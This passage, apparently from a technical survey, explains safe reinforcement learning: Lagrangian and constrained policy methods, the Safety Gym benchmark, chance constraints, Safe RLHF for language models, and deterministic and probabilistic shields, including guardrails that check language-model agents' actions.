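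Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds for constrained Markov decision processes in general. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, so the proof instead describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Total reward and total cost are linear in these frequencies, and any mixture of two policies' frequencies belongs to some policy, so the problem becomes a linear program.

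The proof requires policies that can mix actions freely. If the policy in the example could only choose A or B outright, the best reward within the limit would be 4. The value at the best multiplier would still be 5.2, which leaves a gap of 1.2.

For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues prove an approximate version. If the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within ε in every state, the gap is at most

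$$\bigl(B_0+\lVert\lambda\rVert_1 B\bigr)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ is the largest reward in a single step, $B$ is the largest single-step value of any reward or cost, γ is the discount factor and λ contains the multipliers for a slightly stricter problem. With γ at 0.99, the error ε counts a hundredfold. They concede that most networks used in practice do not meet the condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. Such a network could not divide its choices between a very small and a very large production run, for example.

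The convergence proof also assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the best policy for every value of the multiplier, which is hard to verify for a large network. Even if it does, the theorem covers the multiplier and the value of the Lagrangian, and does not bound the cost of the final policy. In the one-state example, a program that has found the ideal multiplier of 6 may still return the policy that always picks A. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' example of an agent with a base and two regions, no fixed multipliers single out the policy the agent needs. This limits their reading of the duality result, which is that constrained reinforcement learning is hardly more difficult than the ordinary kind, apart from finding the multipliers.

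Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a small grid with two bridges, where the shorter path to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the best path exactly for each value of the multiplier, the duality gap practically vanished. When they took a single learning step per multiplier update, as most practical algorithms do, the gap shrank more slowly and only to around zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases, but it could not learn the task with the coarsest policy representation they tried.

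The theorem also assumes a single set of dynamics. A factory that trains in a simulator might want a policy that stays within the limit for a range of possible plants. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which this requirement produces a gap above zero, which disappears when the uncertainty about the dynamics is removed.

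### Constrained Policy Optimization

A multiplier that rises slowly is a problem for anyone who trains on a real system. Starting with a high multiplier to avoid this can backfire, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. With an initial multiplier of 1,000, simple simulated robots stayed within their limits but often earned much less reward. A high multiplier can also fall before the policy learns anything dangerous. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot with an ordinary multiplier roughly met its limit until it learned to run, at around update 350. The constrained quantity then rose faster than the multiplier.

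Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates a new multiplier for every update instead of carrying one over. It searches near the current policy $\pi_k$ for the policy with the most estimated reward, subject to

$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A^c\bigr]\le d\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The left condition limits the predicted cost after the update. The prediction uses the states that the old policy visited, so it is accurate only for small changes. The right condition therefore keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones, as measured by the average KL divergence. For a large network, CPO replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations and solves the resulting small problem. It then shortens the step if it would break a condition on the sampled data. If no nearby policy meets the limit,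 CPO uses that update only to reduce the cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of this problem has an expected cost of at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The squared term in the denominator makes this bound very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and $\epsilon_c$ = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. If a step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total cost above 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and training would hardly move.

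CPO did much better in experiments than the bound guarantees. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit throughout training. A method with an ordinary multiplier usually satisfied the limit by the end, but often overshot or overcorrected along the way. Fixed penalties did worse. For the four-legged robot in the circle task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to huge costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

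### Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO and the Lagrangian methods on harder problems and got the opposite result. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, simulates three robots, which are a point that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target. Danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects are in the way. Each combination of robot and task has two constrained difficulty levels, making 18 environments. The layout changes at random in each episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

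The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. The table shows averages over all 18 environments at the end of training, relative to PPO without any constraint. The violation column shows how much of PPO's excess over the limit remained. TRPO is a related algorithm that also keeps updates small.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate over training |
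|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two Lagrangian methods removed almost all of the excess, and CPO removed less than half. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to errors in its approximations, which probably matter more in harder environments. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that had improved CPO's results in the earlier study. Achiam was an author of both studies, so a bias against CPO is unlikely. Still, they used only three seeds, tuned the settings by hand, and warn that the algorithms may not be performing at their best.

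The safety constraint greatly reduced reward. PPO-Lag earned 35% of PPO's reward on the easier level and 13% on the harder one. With Doggo, PPO-Lag earned nothing, even though unconstrained PPO learned to walk and complete the tasks. A robot that barely does its task can satisfy most safety limits, so a low violation score means little without the reward.

The cost rate also shows that algorithms like PPO-Lag have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, because they discard their data after each update. Ray and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit on how safe such methods can be during training, and suggest that algorithms with a memory or a model of the environment could do better.

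### Damping the multiplier

In most Safety Gym environments that Stooke and colleagues tried, the costs under an ordinary multiplier oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly. The one-state example shows where the oscillation comes from. Suppose that the policy and the price both change gradually, with $\dot p=6-\lambda$ and $\dot\lambda=\alpha(p-0.2)$, where a dot denotes the rate of change and α sets the speed of the price. Together they give

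$$\ddot p+\alpha\,(p-0.2)=0,$$

which is the equation of a frictionless spring. As long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1, it swings around 0.2 forever. In most real problems, the curvature of the reward and cost functions provides some friction, but not necessarily enough.

Stooke and colleagues add friction by making the price depend on the current cost as well as on the accumulated excess. In the example, this adds a term $\beta\dot p$ to the change in the price, and the equation becomes

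$$\ddot p+\beta\dot p+\alpha\,(p-0.2)=0,$$

so the swings die out. Engineers know the idea from proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which regulates heating systems and much else. The complete rule is

$$\lambda=\max\bigl(0,\ K_P\,(J_c-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\,\max(0,\ J_c-J_c^{\text{prev}})\bigr),$$

where $I$ is the accumulated excess, which cannot fall below zero, and $J_c^{\text{prev}}$ is the cost in the previous round. The $K_P$ term responds at once to an excess. The $K_D$ term raises the price while the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. Setting both to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

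On a Doggo task with limits between 50 and 200, the $K_P$ term removed most of the oscillation without much loss of reward. Updating the ordinary multiplier faster also removed it, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The $K_D$ term prevented overshoot. Making every reward 10 times larger also makes the correct multiplier 10 times larger, so settings that work for one task can fail on another. To address this, Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost term to match the size of the reward term, and training then looked nearly the same when rewards were ten times larger or smaller.

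Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between it and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. The paper also shows that the mean cost is a poor guide to the worst episodes. In a task with a simulated car, the PID method had a mean cost of 13.7 per episode during training, but the worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83. The ordinary multiplier had a higher mean, 16.7, but its worst 1% cost at least 64. The method that *Saute RL* proposes includes the remaining safety budget in the state. Its mean cost was 0.2, and at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost. Its task score was 2.81, close to the others' 2.91.

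Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, find that training with either ordinary or PID multipliers still produces oscillations and frequent safety violations. They replace PID control with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and report up to 74% fewer violations in their own experiments. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate multiplier for every state, so that staying well under the limit in one state cannot make up for exceeding it in another. Because these multipliers are learned, they can also be wrong in states the program has rarely visited.

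### Limits on the probability of a violation

A user who wants at least 95% of episodes to contain no violation at all needs a chance constraint, and could apply the multiplier to that probability instead of the expected cost. The gradient of the probability has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{safe})=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{\text{safe}\}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

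The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\text{safe}\}$ is 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that estimates of this gradient have a high variance, because the indicator has the same value for every action in the episode. If a robot hits a wall at step 150 of 200, the estimate does not show which actions caused the collision. If the terms for the individual steps are roughly independent, the noise in a sum of 200 of them is about 14 times the noise in one. If the early policies are never safe, every sampled indicator is 0 and the estimate contains no information.

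A common substitute is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to 0.05, which by Boole's inequality keeps the probability of any violation in an episode to at most 5%. This gives feedback on each step, but it can be far too strict. A policy that becomes unsafe in 1% of episodes and stays unsafe for 100 steps each time has an expected count of 1, twenty times the limit, although its probability of a violation is only 1%.

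Chen and Paternain generalise both versions by looking at windows of $N+1$ consecutive steps. Their constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=N}^{T}\ \prod_{u=t-N}^{t}\mathbf{1}\{s_u\ \text{safe}\}\Bigr]\ \ge\ T+1-N-\delta,$$

which means that the expected number of windows containing a violation is at most δ. With $N=0$, each window is a single step and the constraint is the limit on unsafe steps. With $N=T$, the only window is the whole episode and the constraint is the probability limit. For every $N$ in between, Boole's inequality again guarantees a probability of violation of at most δ.

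However, a larger $N$ does not always make the constraint less strict. With $N=5$, one brief violation in the middle of an episode makes six windows unsafe, so the constraint is stricter about such violations than the limit on single steps. The practical advantage is more local feedback. The algorithm gives a bonus of λ at each step whose last six states were all safe, but it adjusts λ according to whether whole episodes were safe, so it still targets the right probability.

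They tested it in six tasks of 200 steps each, with a target of 95% safe episodes. Each cell in the table gives the reward and the share of safe episodes at the end of training.

| Task | Single steps ($N=0$) | Windows ($N=5$) | Whole episode ($N=T$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 373.8; 60% | 379.9; 87% | 3.1; 61% |
| Car, run | 240.7; 56% | 230.3; 88% | 71.2; 87% |
| Ball, circle | 103.3; 63% | 142.9; 84% | 18.1; 81% |
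| Car, circle | 54.9; 75% | 63.7; 82% | 26.9; 96% |
| Ball, reach | 0.93; 66% | 1.48; 80% | −0.66; 76% |
| Car, reach | 1.18; 89% | 1.69; 88% | 0.01; 97% |

The window constraints gave the best compromise in most tasks, but 12% to 20% of episodes still contained a violation, where the user had allowed 5%. Only the whole-episode constraint made 95% of episodes safe, in two tasks with the car, and it earned less than half as much reward there. Chen and Paternain describe the results as converged. But under their update rule, the multiplier keeps rising on average while fewer than 95% of episodes are safe, so it had not settled. Their theorem guarantees that any policy that satisfies the window constraint is safe enough, but not that training will find one.

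### Language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. If one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a harmful answer can still score well by being very helpful.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a language model as the policy in a constrained problem. People judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements train a cost model. The language model then learns to maximise expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost. As in PPO-Lag, the weight on cost is a multiplier that is adjusted during training, so the developers don't have to fix it in advance.

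The average now covers prompts as well as answers. Suppose a seriously harmful answer has a cost of 10, a harmless one has a cost of 0, and the limit is 0.1. A model that gives a seriously harmful answer to 1% of prompts meets the limit, even if those are the prompts in which people ask for something dangerous. The cost model can also be wrong, particularly about unusual answers that the language model may produce as training raises its reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* notes that *Safe RLHF* does not formally guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet even the average limit.

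*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), one of its successors, supplies more theory by proving that its two algorithms converge to the global optimum at a polynomial rate in the number of updates and human comparisons. It covers continuing interactions of varying length, where earlier work assumed a fixed length. The algorithms don't fit a reward model. They estimate which way to change the policy by trying slightly altered versions of it and having people compare the results.

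People also read the answers that the altered versions produce, and some of these could be harmful. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training, including the altered ones, to satisfy the constraints, and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability. The algorithm draws on interior-point methods, which add a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues noted that these methods usually need to start from a policy within the limit, so a developer would first have to make the language model safe enough by other means. The constraint still applies to each policy's expected cost, not to each answer.

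### Why the limit holds only on average

The multiplier responds to a measured average, and a small sample can miss rare disasters. Suppose the factory uses batches of 30 episodes, as Safety Gym did for its simpler robots, and sets a limit of 25 overload hours. It trains the erratic policy, which overloads the grid for all 1,000 hours in 2.5% of episodes. About 47% of batches would then contain no overload, and the multiplier would fall after each of them. A batch with one bad episode would show an average of 33 hours, only slightly above the limit.

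A stricter limit on the expected cost can also bound the chance of a bad episode. By Markov's inequality, a policy with an expected cost of at most 0.25 has at most a 1% chance of 25 or more overload hours in an episode. But this limit is a hundred times lower than 25, which will usually reduce the reward. It is also harder to measure, since a policy exactly at the limit would produce only 7.5 overload hours per batch on average. The 1% bound also depends on the true expected cost being at most 0.25, which training aims for but doesn't guarantee.

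The multiplier affects the policy only during training. Afterwards, the factory runs only the policy network, which does not check whether the next action will overload the grid. If a new customer or an ageing machine makes overloads more frequent, the network keeps choosing actions as before until someone retrains it.

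## How does a shield block unsafe actions?

A shield is a separate component that checks each of a policy's actions, during training and afterwards, and lets only safe ones through. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to reinforcement learning. The paper's shield enforces a hard constraint from the first training step, however bad the policy is, but it needs a model of the environment before training starts.

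### From a rule to a game

The designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. If $p$ is a statement such as "the valve is open", $\mathbf{X}p$ means that $p$ holds at the next step, and $\mathbf{G}p$ means that it holds at every step from now on. Any violation of the rule must be detectable after finitely many steps. "The tank never overflows" is therefore allowed, but "someone eventually cleans the tank" is not, because there is always still time to clean it.

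Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, a controller sets the inflow valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, a closed one lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in some unknown way, and the policy has to learn to keep it low. The rule is

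$$\begin{aligned}&\mathbf{G}(\text{level}>0)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}(\text{level}<100)\\ &\wedge\ \mathbf{G}\bigl((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{close})\to \mathbf{XX}\,\text{close}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close}\bigr)\\ &\wedge\ \mathbf{G}\bigl((\text{close}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{open})\to \mathbf{XX}\,\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open}\bigr).\end{aligned}$$

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed in the next second, it stays closed for two more seconds. The third line is the same rule for opening.

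The simplified model, called an abstraction, has finitely many states and must include everything the real environment might do. For the tank, it contains the water level and the ranges of the flows, but no probabilities and nothing about the heater. The combined problem has only 602 states, each consisting of the water level, the valve setting and how much longer the valve must keep that setting.

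The next step is to treat control as a game between two players. The environment chooses the flows, the controller chooses the valve setting, and the controller loses if the rule is ever broken. A program solves the game backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which each action of the controller could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

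The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region.

In the worst case, the open valve adds 2 litres per second and nothing flows out. Every level from 98 litres up is therefore marked if the valve has to stay open for one more second, and every level from 96 up is marked if it has to stay open for two more. Now suppose that the tank holds 94 litres and the valve has been closed long enough to be opened legally. Opening it cannot cause an overflow in the next second, because the level can reach at most 96. But the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could rise to 98 and then 100. The tank may not overflow, since somebody may draw water, but the controller can no longer rule out an overflow without breaking the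 valve rule. From 93 litres the worst case is 99, so the shield allows the valve to open at 93 litres and blocks it above that.

The same reasoning applies when the tank is nearly empty. The tank can lose 3 litres while the valve is closed for three seconds, so the shield blocks closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the whole shield in less than a second.

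### A list of safe actions or a correction

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions at every step, and the policy chooses from the list. A post-posed shield checks the action the policy chooses and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one. Safety filters do something similar for continuous actions. With 94 litres in the tank and the valve closed, a preemptive shield would list only "close", and a post-posed shield would change "open" to "close".

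Correcting actions works even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain, because the policy doesn't need to take a list of safe actions as input. If the shield also corrects actions during training, the designer has to choose what reward to record for an action that the shield replaced. A penalty teaches the policy to avoid the unsafe action, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy never proposes it. Recording the replacement's reward gives the policy no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

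Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The learning program can then update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

### Action masking

Action masking is a simpler and very common technique. It sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the others:

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)},$$

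where $m(s,a)$ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one. The list from a preemptive shield can serve as the mask. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two in this way, using MaskablePPO, a version of PPO that accepts masks. It computes the shield once, before training.

A programmer who writes a mask by hand usually checks only whether an action immediately breaks a rule, which amounts to a shield that looks one step ahead. This check is enough for some limits, such as the factory's ingredient stock, as long as doing without the ingredient is always acceptable.

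The one-step mask fails in the tank. At 94 litres it allows the valve to open, since the level stays below 100 in the next second. At 96 litres it forbids closing, because of the valve rule, but still allows the valve to stay open. At 98 litres closing would break the valve rule and staying open could cause an overflow, so the mask forbids both and the policy has no action left. Looking three steps ahead would solve the problem here. In a larger plant, the number of steps needed may be unknown, so the game solver continues until it finds no more losing states.

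### What a shield does to learning

A shield and its environment together form a Markov decision process with fewer actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with a shield. The learner may need to observe the shield's internal state, such as the seconds left on the valve, and a post-posed shield must choose replacement actions by a fixed rule.

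The shield provably blocks an action only if the action would be dangerous in some environment that fits the abstraction. The best policy that is safe in all such environments therefore remains available to the learner. If the abstraction is too cautious, however, the shield may rule out the best safe policy for the real environment. Suppose that at least half a litre per second always flows out of the tank. Opening the valve at 95 litres would then lead to 99.5 litres at worst, but a shield designed for a possible outflow of zero would still block it.

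In the experiments, the shields prevented every violation of the specified rules and often made learning faster. A simulated car without a shield still crashed into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface and left the score unchanged. In the tank experiment, all learners found an optimal policy, and the shielded ones found it much sooner. In a grid world with a moving opponent, however, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrected ones found the best path. Shielded learners that proposed a single action, or that received penalties, settled on a worse path, so a theoretical guarantee of convergence is not enough to choose a training setup in practice.

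### Probabilistic shields

A deterministic shield treats a risk of one in a billion like a certain disaster. In many environments every action carries some risk, so the winning region is empty. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow small risks instead. Their model of the environment includes the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. A model checker, a program that computes such quantities for every state of a model, finds the lowest achievable probability of a violation within $h$ steps:

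$$v_h(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe,}\\ \min_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v_{h-1}(s') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $v_0(s)=0$ for every safe state. The risk of an action, $\mathrm{val}(a)$, is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action now and the safest possible actions afterwards. The shield allows action $a$ if

$$\delta\cdot\mathrm{val}(a)\le\min_b\,\mathrm{val}(b).$$

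With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5 it allows actions with up to twice the minimum risk, so if the safest action has a risk of 2%, it allows one with a risk of 3% and blocks one with a risk of 10%.

Because the rule limits risk relative to the safest action, at least one action always remains, but the rule's strictness varies a lot between states. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows actions with a risk of up to 80%. If the safest action has no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that has any.

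Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes. The dots affect the score but not the danger, so the model checker could leave them out, which reduced one maze from about 10<sup>50</sup> states to about 10<sup>12</sup>. This was still far too many to check together, so they computed the shield piece by piece, with a horizon of 10 steps. Computing the shield for the largest maze took almost six hours. The table shows averages over 300 training episodes, where a win means the player collected every dot.

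| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but ghosts still caught the player in 16% of the shielded games in the smallest maze and in all of them in the largest. Jansen and colleagues explain that several ghosts can encircle the player in ways that a ten-step horizon doesn't cover. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful episodes from 16% to 71%.

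A strict shield can also stop the agent from making progress. Jansen and colleagues therefore accept more risk by lowering δ when progress stalls, and restore it afterwards.

### Why a limit on total risk needs a budget

The δ rule limits each action, not the whole episode, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent passes through three stages. In each of the first two, the agent can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% risk of disaster. The last stage carries an unavoidable 10% risk. The total risk is 10% if the agent always chooses the safe action, 19% if it takes one risky action and 27.1% if it takes two.

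Suppose the limit is 20%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the risky action in the first stage because half of 19% is less than 10%. It allows the risky action in the second stage for the same reason, and the agent ends up with a risk of 27.1%. To prevent this, the shield would have to store the agent's first-stage action and use it in the second stage.

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield, even one with memory, can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy alone. In their proof, chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and on each side one action is safe and the other leads to certain disaster. Suppose the limit is 50%. A policy that is reckless on only one side meets the limit, but a policy that is reckless on both has a risk of 100%. When the agent arrives on the left, the shield has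 no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield allows the reckless action on both sides, it lets through the policy with 100% risk, but if it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with a policy that is reckless only there and therefore safe. This conflict doesn't arise when the limit is zero, which is why a deterministic shield can have both properties.

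Heck and colleagues keep the guarantee by giving the policy less freedom. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the policy proposed, provided that the riskiest policy the enlarged shield allows would still meet the limit. The offline version learns from existing records instead. The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignores safety, with the limit set at 20%. The δ-shield in the table compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio.

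| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Deterministic | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% |
| Online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Offline | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Offline, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The δ-shield had no effect here. In some other tests it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the new shields, but this was not guaranteed. The new shields were practical to run in all four test environments, making at least 700 checks per second and using less than 500 MB of extra memory. The largest environment had 87,000 states, which is still small compared with most real plants.

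Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach and make the agent plan its risks in advance. Each state includes a budget $q$, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. The budget starts at the limit for the whole episode. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities $x_a$ and a budget $\alpha(s')$ for every state that might come next, subject to

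$$\sum_a x_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from $s'$, and it equals 1 if $s'$ is unsafe. In the three-stage example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first risk, the chance of disaster uses 0.1 of that budget, and the budget after survival can be at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Taking the second risk for certain would require a budget of 0.19, so the agent can take it with a probability of only about 12%, which brings the total risk to exactly 20%.

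Every policy that follows these rules meets the limit for the whole episode, both during and after training. If β is exact, the best safe policy also remains available. If β is only close, the loss of reward shrinks as β improves, as long as some policy stays strictly below the limit. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the agent now supplies the missing information. In the left-or-right example, the agent has to decide beforehand which side gets the budget.

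Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall compared PPO inside this shield with PPO-Lag and CPO in six small environments, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned clearly more reward than the other two. It learned more slowly than unconstrained PPO, especially where the shortest path was too dangerous. The comparison is a bit uneven because the shield had a correct model of the dangers, while PPO-Lag and CPO had to learn them.

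### When nobody has a correct model

The main objection to shields is that all these guarantees depend on the model. Suppose a new pump can push 3 litres per second into the tank. The old shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the level could be 102. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, so the shield guarantees nothing once such behaviour occurs. A cautious designer could assume 3 litres per second from the start, but the shield would then block opening the valve above 90 litres, leaving the policy less freedom.

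Alshiekh and colleagues reply that a shield needs some model of the environment if an action's safety depends on the state, but that an approximate model is enough. It also needs to cover only the dangers. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes how to generate this model automatically for simulated grid worlds. This works because a grid world's rules already exist as code, which is rarely the case for a furnace.

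Probabilistic shields need probabilities, not just ranges. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from data. Their program computes an interval for each probability so that, with high confidence (say 95%), all the intervals contain the true probabilities. The shield then uses the worst values within the intervals, so the agent meets its limit in the real environment with the same confidence. In their experiments, reward rose with the number of samples, while shields that used single best estimates could violate the limit.

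Estimating a model's unknown probabilities can take a lot of data. If there are 1,000 of them, estimating them all to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 53,000 trials of every relevant action in every relevant state, by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues assume that a simulator or earlier operation has supplied the data. If the agent had to collect the data in a real plant, it would need to try the dangerous actions too.

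In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) learn the transition probabilities and update the shield during training. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% estimate and blocks the action. The agent then collects no more data about that action, so the interval may never shrink. An optimistic shield uses the 10% estimate and allows the action, which produces data but may break the limit. No statistical method removes this dilemma, though a simulator or an experienced operator can.

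*ProSh* (2025) trains a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the risk of actions instead of computing a bound from a model. The theory covers only deterministic environments. The formal guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, so it is weakest early in training, when the critic has little data. For future work, *ProSh* suggests a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy.

### When the state is uncertain

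A shield with a correct model can still allow unsafe actions if its estimate of the current state is wrong. If the tank's gauge can be off by 2 litres, a reading of 93 could mean 95. The shield can track the set of all states consistent with its readings and allow only actions that are safe in every one. It would then have to block opening at any reading above 91. The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the size of the model. One response is to build the shield from smaller ones, the subject of *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025).

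*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses probabilities instead of worst cases. It multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, given the noisy sensor readings, and rescales the results. Suppose a robot would go straight ahead with probability 60% and turn with probability 40%. If, given its sensor readings, going ahead is safe with probability 20% and turning is certainly safe, the new probabilities are about 23% and 77%. The calculation is differentiable, so it works with algorithms like PPO, and the paper claims convergence guarantees in deep reinforcement learning that shields lack if they block actions outright. But the robot still drives towards a probable obstacle almost a quarter of the time, so the shield makes unsafe actions less likely without strictly preventing them.

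### Shields for language-model agents

Language-model agents send emails, edit files and move money. Developers add guardrails that check each proposed action and can block it, rewrite it or refer it to a person, much like a post-posed shield. In AgentSpec, a framework described in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), developers write the rules themselves. *ShieldAgent* (2025) extracts rules from documents such as the EU AI Act and the policies of online platforms, and links each rule to the kinds of action it covers. Before an agent acts, the system retrieves the relevant rules, estimates whether the action complies and reports any rule it would break.

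As in the tank, checking actions one at a time can miss a danger that builds up. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and also to send emails, but doing one after the other could leak the file. Temporal logic can express a suitable rule:

$$\mathbf{G}\bigl(\text{read confidential file}\to\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{send email outside the company}\bigr).$$

The shield can enforce this rule without a model of the internet, because it only needs to track whether the agent has read a confidential file, and it can always block an email. The hard part is deciding which files are confidential. A gauge measures the level in the tank, but another language model may have to interpret the text of a file.

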